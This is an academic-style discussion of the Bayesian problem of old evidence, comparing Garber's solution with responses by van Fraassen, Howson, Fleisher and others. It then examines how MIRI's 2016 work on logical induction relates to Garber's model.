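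Van Fraassen proves that, under these rules, A ⊢ B always has the same probability as "not both A and not-B". Modus ponens prevents it from being higher. It can't be lower either. If the agent learns "not both A and not-B", the probability of A and not-B drops to zero and stays there, so conditional proof makes A ⊢ B certain. Hence A ⊢ B is at least as probable as that statement. The only way van Fraassen sees to avoid this result is to include credences that the agent might have had without knowing e, which brings back the difficulties of imagining a different history of science.

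The theorem is correct, but Garber has good reason to refuse the rule. He had already warned that being certain of "if A, then B" should not force anyone to be certain that A ⊢ B. An astronomer who becomes certain of e by looking through a telescope hasn't proved it from h. Van Fraassen's rule treats observation and proof alike because credences alone don't show how someone became certain. The scientist has to tell them apart by knowing what "h ⊢ e" means. Garber's local Bayesianism already relies on the scientist for this, but as a result we can't tell from his formal conditions which discovery the scientist made.

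### Is the evidence the orbit or the discovery?

Howson argues that even if Garber's agent is coherent and its confidence rises as it should, Garber has drawn the wrong conclusion. Einstein called Mercury's orbit itself an important confirmation of his theory, and physicists have agreed almost unanimously. On Garber's account they were all mistaken, because the discovery that h ⊢ e, rather than the orbit, confirmed the theory. Howson replies that what raises someone's confidence in a theory need not support it, since a drug could also make someone more confident in general relativity.

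He also finds it bizarre that a truth of arithmetic should confirm a theory in physics. Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences as numbers, so "h ⊢ e" becomes a statement about whole numbers. But this statement supports the theory only together with e, which the scientist knows, and a calculation can easily change what we conclude from known facts. A shopkeeper who has seen every receipt may suspect theft only after adding them up. Calling the sum the evidence, rather than the receipts, would be odd, and that favours Howson's description, but the shopkeeper did learn something by adding.

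Howson's alternative follows Roger Rosenkrantz, whose *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian* appeared in the same volume as Garber's paper. In its odds form, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of h by the likelihood ratio, P(e | h) / P(e | not-h). General relativity predicts an excess of 43 arcseconds per century in the movement of Mercury's perihelion, and astronomers had observed 45, give or take 5, so P(e | h) is roughly 1. Howson takes classical gravitation as the only serious rival, and such a figure was extremely improbable on that theory. The ratio is therefore large, so the orbit strongly supports general relativity without any special treatment of entailments.

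Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, cite Jefferys and Berger's calculation of the ratio as about 30 to 1. At that ratio, an initial credence of 0.2 in general relativity (odds of 1 to 4) would rise to about 0.88 (odds of 30 to 4), while an initial credence of 0.01 would rise to only about 0.23.

Howson explains why the starting credence can't be left out. Suppose a fair-looking coin gives a particular number of heads in 100 tosses. One hypothesis is that the coin gives exactly that number and most of the moon is made of green cheese. This hypothesis makes the result certain, so its likelihood ratio is enormous, but it gains nothing because its starting credence is zero or close to it. Howson assumes that general relativity's starting credence isn't negligible, based on the theory's simplicity and the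 judgment of leading physicists, and leaves the exact number open.

A drawback of this solution is that P(e | not-h) can't be the credence of anyone who knows e, since that person's value for it is 1. Howson accepts this. He adopts objective Bayesianism, which treats a probability as a relation between a statement and a specified body of information, rather like entailment, and he leaves e out of that information. He and Peter Urbach once defended a similar calculation for personal credences, but he now regards it as incoherent because a person who is certain of e should not use a lower credence.

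Mortera and Thompson go further and deny that there was ever a problem. They argue that Glymour overlooked the rival theory and misread P(e | h), which is how likely e would be if h were true. We can know that John won a lottery and still say that his win was unlikely if the draw was fair. In another of their examples, a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 99% of cases but gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. A positive result has a probability of about 0.06 and raises the probability of disease from 1% to about 17%, even though we know the result. Statisticians do reason this way, but 0.06 is the probability of a positive result before anyone has seen it, and in the Mercury case there is no such obvious earlier point. Like Howson, Mortera and Thompson have to use something other than the present credence of the person judging the theory.

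The likelihood ratio also doesn't explain what changed in 1915. Howson describes an ideal robot that computes objective probabilities, and considers how it might reason "when informed that GR entails M" (that general relativity entails Mercury's motion). But a robot that knows all of logic would already know this, so its P(h | e) was as high before Einstein's calculation as afterwards. Howson replies that logical omniscience is no worse here than in deductive logic, where we can't decide every sentence but can learn to recognize a proof when someone shows us one. That is a reasonable defence of an ideal standard, but we still need an account of the person Garber was trying to model, who sees the proof and changes their mind.

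In *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, Fleisher (2021) tries to let the orbit count as evidence while using people's actual beliefs. He represents a person's beliefs by several credence functions, each used for different tasks. Someone who can't think of a country with three u's in its name may agree at once that Uruguay is one, because the two questions give access to different information. Similarly, Einstein could evaluate general relativity with a set of beliefs that left out Mercury's orbit, while remaining certain of the orbit for other purposes. In the set without the orbit, P(e) is below 1, so e can support h in the ordinary way. To prevent people from choosing beliefs to get the answer they want, Fleisher requires the sets to reflect similar standards of evidence and proposes rules for removing e, such as giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory value.

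Fleisher argues that Garber is already committed to something like this, since local Bayesianism uses a separate calculator for each problem. He also repeats Earman's objection that students usually hear that general relativity explains Mercury's orbit before they learn the theory in any detail, so for them h ⊢ e is old evidence as well. Conditionalizing on h ⊢ e can't raise their confidence, but a student can still set the orbit aside and ask how strongly it supports the theory. Fleisher's method therefore handles the ahistorical problem better than Garber's. It is less helpful with Einstein's discovery. The usual laws of probability hold within each set of beliefs, so if h entails e, P(e | h) is 1 there even before anyone has done the calculation. The method therefore doesn't explain why Einstein had to finish his calculation before his confidence could rise.

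## What MIRI took from the paper

About thirty years after Garber's paper, artificial intelligence researchers took up the question of how to be uncertain about logic, for reasons that had little to do with the history of science. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was then working on the mathematical theory of how to make advanced AI systems reliable. Its researchers cited Garber, but their goals for a theory of uncertainty about logic differed from his.

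### Why an AI institute studied logical uncertainty

A machine that reasons about software often has a program's full text without knowing what the program will output. In April 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gave the example of an agent choosing between quicksort and mergesort to sort a set of data. The agent could run both to find out which is faster on this data, but that would defeat the purpose of choosing. It knows that quicksort is usually faster, but standard probability theory gives it no way to use that knowledge. Which method is faster here already follows from things the agent knows, so a coherent agent would have to be certain of it. This kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. In 2015, MIRI's *New report* had announced a paper on the subject by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who wanted a better theory of it as a step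 towards building "highly reliable artificial reasoners".

This is the same difficulty Garber found behind Glymour's argument. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, points out that a Bayesian has to know what h implies to work out P(e given h). In a footnote to the April 2016 post, MIRI lists Garber's paper as background reading, along with works by Haim Gaifman, Marcus Hutter and colleagues, and Scott Aaronson, but the post doesn't discuss Garber's paper.

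The post describes two abilities that MIRI wanted a reasoner to have. The reasoner should notice logical relations before it can prove anything about the particular case. For example, its credence that a program will output an odd number and its credence that the program will output an even number should sum to at most 1, even if it can't yet run the program. The reasoner should also fall back on frequencies, for example by giving a credence of about 0.1 to a distant digit of π being a 7. MIRI had found a method for each ability, but the two were hard to reconcile.

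### How a logical inductor works

Later that year, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) presented a single algorithm with both abilities. The paper calls any reasoner that meets its standard a logical inductor. An endless list of sentences, each stating that a particular digit of π is a 7, can show how one works. The digits lie further and further out, so far that nobody can compute the nth one until long after day n.

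A deductive process runs in the background and outputs more theorems over time. By day n, for instance, it might have output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. It will eventually settle every sentence about π on the list, but always late.

Every day, the inductor sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and that price is its credence in the sentence. If the price is 0.3, anyone may buy or sell a share for 30 cents. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

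The traders are strategies for betting against those prices. A trader can use the day's number and all the prices so far, but it must work out its orders in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes on day n can't grow faster than some fixed power of n. This prevents it from computing the distant digits. Its orders must also change gradually as prices change. Otherwise there would be no workable price for a sentence such as "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, so no price would balance the market. If its orders change gradually from buying to selling, at some price in between it does neither.

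A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Many of its shares will be in unsettled sentences, so Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every "world" that is still open. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is open if it agrees with the published theorems and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

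Suppose a tenth of the digits on the list are 7s and no trader can predict which, but the inductor keeps pricing the sentences at 30 cents. A trader could sell one share, wait until the deductive process settles the sentence, and then sell another. It would receive 30 cents for each share and pay out 10 cents on average, gaining 20 cents a share in the long run. Its losses would be limited, because it would never have more than one unsettled share and the steady gain would eventually outweigh any run of bad luck. This trader would exploit the market, so the prices of a logical inductor can't stay at 30 cents and have to approach 10 cents. When the deductive process reaches a particular digit, the price of the sentence about it moves towards 0 or 1.

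Under the usual definition of coherence, a credence of 0.1 in a sentence that states a particular digit of π is irrational, because someone who knows the digit can win a bet against it. The new criterion excludes that bettor, because it counts credences as irrational only if a limited reasoner could carry out a strategy that wins an unlimited amount against them. The result about π assumes that no such strategy can predict the digits, which seems likely but nobody has proved.

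Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. For any single trader, they can find prices at which that trader makes no trades. Their algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets prices that even this trader can't exploit. They don't intend the program for practical use. They call its running time "abysmal", and there is no computable limit on how long its prices may take to become reasonable.

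### What the 2016 paper says about Garber

Garrabrant and colleagues say little about Garber. In their review of earlier work, they correctly credit him with naming the problem of old evidence in response to Glymour. They add that Eells "revealed flaws in Garber's arguments", but don't list the flaws. Elsewhere, they write that Garber and Jeffrey "have speculated" that solving the problem of logical omniscience would shed light on the problem of old evidence.

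Garber built a model without logical omniscience and proved that discovering that a theory entails known evidence can raise confidence in the theory. He left to intuition whether Einstein, Newton and Copernicus had in fact reasoned this way.

The paper also leaves out Garber's main technical idea. Citing Good and Glymour, Garrabrant and colleagues write that nobody can satisfy both coherence and Bayes' theorem without being logically omniscient. This is true if coherence covers every logically possible state of the world. But Garber's agent is coherent over the states of a small language, updates by Bayes' theorem, and can still doubt that h ⊢ e. There are reasons to be dissatisfied with this kind of coherence, some of which Eells gave, but it is still an answer to the claim.

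A year later, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues published a shortened version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which repeats their remarks about the name and about Eells. The original listed seventeen things one might want from a good reasoner who is uncertain about logic, but the shortened version lists twelve and leaves out old evidence.

### Old evidence on MIRI's list

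Logical inductors satisfy the first twelve desiderata on the original list. Garrabrant and colleagues designed them to satisfy only two of these, that a computer can carry out the method and that nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice. They then proved that the other ten follow. The last item on the list, Desideratum 17, requires that when a limited reasoner thinks of a new theory that neatly accounts for anomalies in the old one, "old evidence should count as evidence in favor of the new theory".

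Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence only in a weak sense. Over time, inductors get better at finding patterns in data they already have, and their later prices reflect those patterns. A strong solution, they say, would explain how an algorithm could generate new scientific theories. Inductors do this only by "sheer brute force", going through every polynomial-time method of detecting patterns.

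A version of Glymour's problem also arises in the market. Once the deductive process has published e, the price of e moves towards a dollar. A trader based on a new theory that implies e can still buy shares in e, but it pays about a dollar for each and gets a dollar back, so it earns almost nothing for explaining e. The old data can only help it find other sentences whose prices are wrong.

Garrabrant and colleagues ask for new theories because they see the problem differently from Garber. On their account, a perfect Bayesian keeps track of every possible hypothesis all the time, and so never has the experience of thinking of a new one and then rewarding it for explaining old facts. Human scientists do, and the paper places Einstein's difficult work in inventing his theory. (It also has astronomers knowing about the anomaly for hundreds of years before Einstein, although Le Verrier first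 computed it in the middle of the nineteenth century.)

Garber knew of this question and set it aside. In a note, he wrote that the problem of how Bayesians should deal with new theories at all is closely related to his own, and especially difficult for someone who wants a single language for all of science. Since he rejected that ambition, he declined to speculate about the problem. He assumed that a scientist can add a new hypothesis to the list at any time, with a credence that may reflect what the scientist already knows about how it relates to past evidence. He asked what happens next, when the scientist works out what the hypothesis entails.

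An agent can have either limitation without the other. An agent that has listed every possible theory but hasn't worked out their consequences will never think of a new theory, but it can still discover that one on its list entails Mercury's orbit. Garber was trying to explain this kind of discovery. An agent that knows all of logic but hasn't thought of general relativity can't make it, because it will see that the theory entails the orbit as soon as it thinks of the theory.

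A machine that was good at inventing theories would still need rules for changing its credences when it worked out their consequences. Garber's model wouldn't meet MIRI's standard for a strong solution even if everything in it were right, because it doesn't produce the theories itself. That standard is reasonable for people who want to build a reasoner, but it seems too demanding for solving Glymour's problem, since we can ask why Einstein became more confident in November 1915 without first explaining how he thought of general relativity.

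### Was Garber a precursor?

Garrabrant and colleagues don't call Garber a precursor. They instead describe Hacking's approach as similar in spirit to their own, and Garber said nearly the same of his own solution. Both may therefore owe more to Hacking than the later work owes to Garber's. Garrabrant and colleagues don't themselves make the comparison of the two theories that follows.

The clearest similarity is in what counts as a possible state of the world. Garber's calculator treats "h ⊢ e" as an atom that can be true or false. An inductor does the same with any sentence that isn't built from simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not", including "1 + 1 = 2" and every sentence that begins with "for all" or "there exists". A theorem prover connected to the algorithm gives it only reports about numbered sentences, such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and "#8517 is false", and it has to learn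 from these how the sentences are related. Like Garber's agent, it may at first give a probability below 1 to logical truths such as "everything red is red".

Garber's agent must be coherent over these states at every moment, whereas inductors use them only to value the traders' shares, and their prices may be incoherent for a while. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an inductor on day 17 assigns 0.01 to a sentence and 0.12 to the conjunction of that sentence with another, although a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. This incoherence is a fault, but it lets inductors avoid Eells's objection that Garber demands too much knowledge of long tautologies.

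Inductors can arrive at sensible credences without a scientist to supply the starting ones. This is their main advance over Garber, who never attempted it, and it doesn't come from anything in his paper. His rules allow a credence of 0.1 that a distant digit of π is a 7, but they also allow 0.9. Garber found this acceptable because he was designing a tool for scientists who already have opinions. MIRI wanted a machine that could do without that help, and the criterion forces an inductor's credence towards 0.1.

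In other ways, inductors are closer to the ideas Garber rejected. One was the global robot, which had a single language for all of science. An inductor assigns a price to every sentence in its language and, like the robot, is supposed to form its credences by itself. But its language needn't cover everything. Garrabrant and colleagues say any collection of atoms that can be true or false will do, even the bits of a webcam image.

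Another was Good's evolving probability model, on which coherence is a goal that a person approaches. Garber complained that the theorems of probability would then hold only "at the limit, at the end of inquiry". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that inductors do become coherent in the limit, where the price of each sentence has settled. But they also prove results about earlier times. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For large enough n, the prices of the three possible outputs on input n will add up to nearly 1 by day n, even if the program won't finish running until long afterwards. Garber had feared that if coherence were only a goal, little could be said about a rational person's beliefs at any given time. These results reduce that worry but don't remove it, because nobody can say in advance how large n has to be.

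Garber had three further objections to Good's model, which apply to inductors to different degrees. One is that the model doesn't determine how confidence in h should change after the discovery that h ⊢ e. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues built gives a definite price for every sentence on every day. But the criterion that is supposed to make those prices rational allows almost anything in the short run. By a theorem they call closure under finite perturbations, a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed in any way on any finite number of days. They give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23.

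Suppose that on day 100 the deductive process publishes a proof that h entails e, and that the price of h was 0.4 the day before. The criterion allows the new price to be 0.75, 0.4 or 0.25, and to stay there for the next million days. It doesn't even require the price of "h ⊢ e" to rise on day 100, whereas Good's rule at least sets P(e given h) to 1 immediately. We therefore can't use the criterion to judge whether Einstein's increased confidence in 1915 was reasonable.

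The criterion is about the long run. A trader could profit from an inductor that kept responding badly to discoveries like this if the deductive process eventually settled every bet, as it does for digits of π. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that inductors learn the right frequencies for sentences that the process will eventually prove or disprove. No proof will ever settle whether general relativity is true, so this guarantee doesn't cover the theories that Glymour was writing about.

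Garber also objected that Good's model has one rule for learning logical truths and another for learning empirical ones. Inductors do better because the deductive process can output observations as well as theorems, and the inductor adjusts its prices to both in the same way. But closure under finite perturbations leaves even the response to an experiment undetermined, and Garber had warned that a loose rule would do this. The algorithm's own way of responding is definite, but Garrabrant and colleagues admit in the shortened version that it is "not very transparent".

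Garber's most serious objection was that Good's rule can't handle old evidence at all. Logical inductors don't have this problem. If their language can describe computations, it can also express "there is a proof of e from h". This sentence can have a probability well below 1 while e has a probability close to 1, and when the sentence's probability changes, the probability of h can change too.

One can apply Garber's rule directly. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditionalizing all of an inductor's prices on a further sentence yields an inductor for the theory with that sentence added. So on any day we can calculate the price of h given h ⊢ e. As in Garber's model, the result depends on the price of the conjunction of h and h ⊢ e, and the criterion doesn't fix that price on any particular day.
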